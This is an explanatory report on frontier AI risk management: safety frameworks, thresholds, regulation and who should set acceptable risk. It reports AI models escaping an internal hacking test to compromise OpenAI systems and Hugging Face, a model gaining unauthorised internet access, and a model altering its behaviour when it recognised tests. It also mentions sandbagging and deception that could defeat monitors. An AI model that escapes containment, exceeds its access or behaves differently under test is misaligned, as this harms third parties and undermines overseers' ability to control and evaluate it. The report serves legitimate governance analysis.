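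The most obvious remedy is to spread companies across several models, though this raises the chance that some of them will fail. If five of the ten companies at the start of this section use one model and five use another, and flaws in the two are independent, the chance that all ten fail falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance that at least five fail rises to 2%, because either model can now go wrong. A supervisor who fears the collapse of a whole sector should welcome that trade-off, while an individual company gains little from it. Its own risk is still 1%, and it may have to accept a less accurate model. Companies are therefore unlikely to create enough variety by themselves.

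Variety also has to address the cause of the error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from chance in the training process from those that come from the data. Training again on the same data can help with chance errors but does little about gaps in the data. Suppose one in every 1,000 good borrowers belongs to an unusual group, and lenders train their models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records contain nobody from the group, in which case every lender's model may reject the group's members. To get that chance below 1%, the lenders need about 4.6 times as many records, and training more models on the original records would not reduce it.

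Staggering updates is cheaper than buying different models. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when to install them. If one of the ten companies received each new model a week before the others, a flaw that appeared within that week would stop one company instead of ten. This would work for a crash, but a credit model's errors in judging borrowers might not show up for a year, by which time all ten companies would be using the model.

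## How AI developers adapted risk management to catastrophic harm

When thousands of companies use the same model, only its developer can correct it for all of them. The developer is also the first to learn what a new model can do. But if someone used a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to make a biological weapon, nearly all the victims would have no connection to the developer. Under enterprise risk management (ERM), which measures risks against the developer's own objectives, that harm may hardly count.

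### From internal audit to safety frameworks

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), was among the first to propose that AI developers use corporate risk management tools. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, released in December 2022, adapts the three lines model to AI developers, with research and product teams as the first line. One expected benefit was finding risks that nobody was responsible for.

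In 2023 Schuett argued in a second article that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Auditors who report to the board could find safety practices that do not work, give directors more accurate information than executives might, and hear from whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the approach depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practices. Schuett presented internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be enough.

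The developers started from their models' capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 13 more developers agreed to write their own. These policies are now known as frontier safety frameworks.

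In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found it striking that AI developers' early safety frameworks generally neither built on the risk management literature nor cited it. Developers adopted the corporate vocabulary later, partly because of such critics and partly because of the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework among its influences and has a section on "risk acceptance determination".

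### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for capabilities such as hacking. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new ones.

Testers first run automated evaluations. A low score can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so experts then examine the model more closely. When experts have been unable to rule out that a model crossed the threshold, OpenAI has sometimes treated it as having done so.

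Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the required safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and one at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

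On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's thresholds also affect what customers can buy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore blocks some biological and hacking requests in Fable, the general version, and offers the less restricted Mythos only to users it has vetted.

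The steps correspond fairly well to the ERM cycle:

| ERM | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|
| Set objectives and a risk appetite | Describe the severe harm to prevent |
| Identify risks | Choose a few dangerous capabilities |
| Score likelihood and impact | Test whether the model has crossed a threshold |
| Treat the risk | Apply the safeguards for that threshold |
| Monitor and report | Retest the model, publish a report, inform the board |

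The third row is an improvement for this purpose. Nobody knows how likely a biological attack is, but testers can find out whether a model gives useful help with one, and the developer can act on that result without estimating a probability. The second row is weaker, because a framework covers only the capabilities its developer chose. OpenAI requires, among other criteria, that a risk be "measurable" before fully tracking it. It puts some dangers that do not yet qualify, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, into a separate research category.

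OpenAI's governance framework counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. The company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not state how probable such an incident must be for the risk to be unacceptable. By contrast, a manufacturer whose board tolerates risk scores up to 9 has a crude limit, but its managers can tell when they have exceeded it.

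### A limit borrowed from aviation

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, would start with risk tolerance, which they define as the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity. In aviation, the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Their example for AI is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

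The developer then sets thresholds in pairs. If the model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous capability, the safeguards must reach a certain score too. If they cannot, development stops. Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third.

Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model for a $500 million cyberattack, and each group that gets past the safeguards has a fixed, independent chance of success.

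| Tolerated chance of at least one attack a year | Chance of success for a group that gets past the safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 90% |
| 10% | 20% | About 97% |
| 1% | 5% | About 99% |
| 1% | 20% | About 99.7% |

Without the first column, nobody can judge whether safeguards that stop 95% of the groups are good enough, so a developer that deploys them anyway has chosen a risk tolerance without stating it.

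The hard part is estimating the figures in the second column. Campos and colleagues suggest that experts do this using tests of the model as evidence, but admit that linking capabilities to risks this way remains difficult.

The rest of their proposal would be familiar to a corporate risk manager. It includes a risk register that lists inherent and residual risk, a named owner for each risk, a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks, and internal and external auditors. But they also want developers to report on risks to society as well as risks to the company. They argue that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do, developers should publish their own tolerance and consult the public about it.

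### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI later used the proposal to grade developers' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

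| Area | Median | Best company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows the scores of a hypothetical company that copies the best competitor on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, using only existing practices. The potential gain is largest in governance, where other industries offer models, and smallest in analysis, where the methods may not exist yet.

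None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list. None stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. xAI gave a severity of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI gave one of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but neither gave a probability. Independent checks were also rare, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which Schuett had recommended two years earlier.

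The scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and one that breaks its promises can still score well. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a report on the model and its tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The grading is also less independent than it looks, because three of the paper's authors had helped write the proposal behind the criteria, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, with its framework. However, readers who doubt the scores can still easily confirm from the published texts that the probabilities and audit functions are missing.

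Vague wording was common too. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing, often without specifying who makes the final decision. The law may encourage this, because vague promises are harder to violate and California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The code's chapter on safety and security requires a signatory to:

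- write a framework and give it to the European AI Office, the regulator for these models
- assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model
- define measurable risk tiers, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risks are not acceptable
- protect the model against misuse and theft
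- send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release
- involve independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm

Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The code has adopted something close to the model Schuett recommended, with three lines and a board above them.

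OpenAI, one of the signatories, applies these rules through a governance framework. The company considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes, and the legal department oversees changes to the framework. The sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons have detailed tiers, but the section on manipulation is still "exploratory".

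The code does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Developers define what risk is acceptable and justify it, and the AI Office can question the justification. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so developers have some reason to take the questions seriously. But an official who thinks a developer has accepted too much risk cannot point to a figure comparable to aviation's one in a billion.

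### Two pauses at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of the company's research systems and then the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that testers had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full ability, but had not told the models to target Hugging Face.

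The attack happened before any release, so a rule about deployment could not have prevented it. The Preparedness Framework does require safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical.

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as signs of growing risk. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October, in a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

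During that second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An activity on a risk register normally continues unless someone shows that the risk is too high, whereas with a safety case, developers must persuade reviewers that the activity is safe enough before it may continue. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

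According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses show that a developer will sometimes interrupt expensive work for safety. But both came after a containment failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

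### What "low" means at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes the form of a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) divides the argument into eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

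Readers can challenge each claim separately, which they couldn't do with a single score. But the words are imprecise. If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means between 60% and 80%, the chance of a catastrophe from a model that would attempt one ranges from 0.2% (1% × 20%) to 2% (5% × 40%). The calculation also assumes that the two claims fail independently, but a model good enough at deception to escape detection might also be good at defeating the precautions.

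In September Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In November it kept the rating at "low" for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but acknowledged that signs of test awareness made the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

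cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tests, but recognises 430 of them as tests and always behaves well in those. The rate when it thinks the situation is real is then 10 in 570, or about 1.8% instead of 1%. That correction is modest, but if the model recognised every test, the results would reveal almost nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

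In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts the "low" rating but describes the threshold decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, which Mowshowitz thinks is usually right. He disagrees, however, with its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by such automation, as grounds for much stronger precautions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate may not measure the same thing as the threshold, since the policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers,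 but no outsider had the authority to decide whether the model had crossed it.

METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR (2026) discloses that it was not paid and that it wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved it, an arrangement that would be unusual in a financial audit.

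### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

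An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous and "many" is not a count, so the report cannot show how common these doubts are. It does show that while the public sees a rating of "low" for a released model, some of the people who work with its unreleased successors are debating whether to build them at all. The rating and the doubts can both be accurate, because they concern different models, but a framework that reports mainly on released models gives outsiders little warning about the next ones.

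### Who should set the limit

On one reading, these events show that risk management can be extended to severe harm. The thresholds led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards for Astra and Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Anthropic raised its own risk rating, and OpenAI stopped training twice. Companies also improved their methods within months, which regulators seldom do.

The other reading is that a company should not be the final judge of risks it imposes on other people. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $20 billion and benefit customers by another $20 billion, but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, which exceeds the $40 billion benefit, so society should refuse. But if the developer is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is $10 billion, less than the $20 billion it would earn, so a developer that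 considers only its shareholders will release the model.

Anthropic's policy aims for benefits that exceed the costs "from the perspective of the world at large", but competition limits what the company is willing to promise. Until February 2026, it was committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

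The argument about competitors may be correct, but it supports the second reading. If no company can keep to a limit alone, someone has to impose it on all of them. Anthropic similarly writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI has asked governments for common accountability rules and stronger public testing before deployment.

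An outside authority would not have better measurements of the risk than developers do. Aviation's risk limit works because regulators can check it against millions of flights and a record of crashes, but no official could now verify that a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1%. One country's authority also cannot bind developers elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect mistakes from a regulator, but the companies lack the same data and profit from judging the risk acceptable. Developers will probably remain ahead in the scientific task of estimating the risk. That expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear, because that is not a scientific question.

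An authority could start work without a numerical limit. It could appoint the outside testers and publish their findings unedited, take confidential reports from employees, and order a halt that the company could not lift alone. It would need these powers before release as well as at release, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models the company had not yet released.
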